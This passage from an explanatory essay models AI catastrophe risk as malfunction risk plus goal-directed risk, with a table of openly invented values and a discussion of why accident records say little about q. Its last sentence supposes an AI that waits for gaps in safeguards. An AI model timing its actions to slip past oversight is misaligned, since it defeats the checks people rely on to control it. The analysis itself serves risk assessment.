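The table uses invented values of 0.1% for m and 10% for s. The last column shows the total if the malfunction risk is ten times lower.

| Chance of acting on a wrong aim (q) | Total risk | Goal-directed share | Total if m is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | none | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 50% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 91% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 5.1% | 98% | 5.0% |

If there is no chance that AI will act on a wrong aim, the estimated risk of catastrophe depends entirely on the accident record. If that chance is 10%, a tenfold error in the malfunction risk hardly changes the estimate. Accident rates therefore matter most to people who already think AI is very unlikely to act on a wrong aim, and the rates can't show whether those people are right.

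Nobody has a record from which to calculate q or s. Wisakanto and colleagues give orders of magnitude, which avoids false precision but leaves a very wide range. If q and s could each be anywhere from 1% to 100%, the goal-directed risk could be anywhere from 0.01% to 100%.

The two parts are also hard to keep separate, as in Anthropic's break-ins, which began with a human mistake. Accident records can help estimate how often people make such mistakes, ignore warnings or leave safeguards switched off, all of which affect s. But a safeguard that is missing 1% of the time reduces the risk a hundredfold only if the system acts at a random moment, and may barely reduce it if the system can wait for the gap.
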